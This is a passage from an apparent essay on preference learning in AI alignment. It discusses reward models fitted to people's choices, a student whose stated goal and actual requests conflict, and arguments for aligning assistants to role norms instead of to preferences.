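Engineers can combine the two kinds of evidence. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) lets a user type a request in ordinary language, such as for fewer arguments. A language model estimates how well each post fits the request, and the system adds this estimate to the usual weighted sum. Someone still has to set the weight on the request, which determines how far a user's stated wishes can override their behavior.

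### Assistants that hear the goal

A conversational assistant gets both kinds of evidence all the time. A student may say on Monday that they want to learn to solve statistics problems, then ask for the finished homework on Thursday night.

Developers train these assistants partly on people's choices. They show someone two responses to the same request, record which one the person picks, and fit a reward function r to many such choices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the standard formula:

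P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options with α = 1. A person comparing two responses probably pays more attention than someone scrolling, but the method still infers what people value from what they pick.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that people who make a certain kind of request may prefer different answers from other people. For example, medical experts ask more specialized questions and also like more technical answers. A system trained on their choices may learn to give technical answers to specialized questions, which won't suit a patient who asks the same question.

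Differences in people's goals cause a similar problem. Suppose 70% of the people who ask for help with a statistics problem just want it done, and value a full solution two points above a hint. The other 30% want to learn, and value the hint two points above the solution. People will then choose the solution about 65% of the time. A system that doesn't account for these goals will estimate that the solution is 0.63 points better for everybody, including the learners.

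Estimating rewards separately for people with different goals would fix this for a learner who reliably picks hints, but not for the student on Thursday night, who wants to learn and picks the solution anyway. That student's choices resemble those of someone who never cared about learning, just as the naive person who wanted to be fit behaved exactly like the person who enjoyed being a gym member.

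Researchers could study this by asking students to state a goal at the start of term and then randomly giving them one of two assistants. One would grant every request, and the other would offer a hint first and remind them of the goal. The researchers would mainly measure how much the students learned and which assistant they chose for the next term, asking them at a time when no homework was due. Ratings collected the night before a deadline would probably favor the assistant that did the homework.

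An assistant may also change what the student wants. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and general values, and argue that using AI systems can alter all of them. A student who gets the solution every time may stop caring about statistics. The student's behavior and stated wishes would then agree, and an assistant that aimed only to match preferences would appear to have succeeded. Kanwal and Tran think developers should instead ask whether people would, on reflection, endorse how a system is changing them. They rely on argument and earlier psychology, and don't report a trial of any assistant.

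### Should an assistant follow preferences at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, argues that preferences are the wrong target. It criticizes what it calls the preferentist approach, which holds that people act more or less to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximize expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that one serving many people should satisfy their preferences added together.

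Part of the objection is that people work out their preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes have no ranking at all because they can't weigh two values on one scale. A reward function assigns a number to every option, so it ranks options even when the person doesn't. Preferences also shift over time and between contexts. If on Monday a student would rather learn the material, and on Thursday would rather have the assignment finished, an assistant instructed to satisfy the student's preferences still doesn't know what to do.

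The paper proposes instead to align each system with norms suited to its role. A narrow tool would follow standards for its task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. The people a system affects should negotiate and agree on these norms. Whether a system should give the student the answer on request would then depend largely on its purpose, since a good calculator gives the answer and a good tutor doesn't simply hand it over.

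A defender of preferences can reply that negotiated norms still depend on preferences, since people negotiating a norm for tutors will argue for the one they prefer. The outcome may also depend on who has the time and organization to take part. Li (2026) raises a related worry in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, that the burden of explaining their values could fall on groups with fewer means to do so. Norms could also be paternalistic. Preference satisfaction became a popular measure of welfare partly because it lets people judge their own lives, and a norm against helping people smoke, for example, would override Frankfurt's willing addict as well as the unwilling one.

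The first reply only partly succeeds. Agreeing on a rule that everyone can accept is different from adding up what everyone wants, because a large group's mild preference can't simply outweigh a small group's serious objection. The worry about paternalism is stronger. A decent tutor or doctor asks what the person is trying to achieve, so a role norm that ignored preferences would be a bad one.

Norms, however, can supply assumptions that more data on preferences cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no record of behavior can separate a person's preferences from their mistakes without outside assumptions. A company that ranks a feed by clicks has already made one, usually without asking its users. A role norm could openly state a different one. For example, a tutoring assistant might keep to the goal a student set on Monday by offering a hint first on Thursday, and give the solution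 if the student says plainly that the goal has changed.
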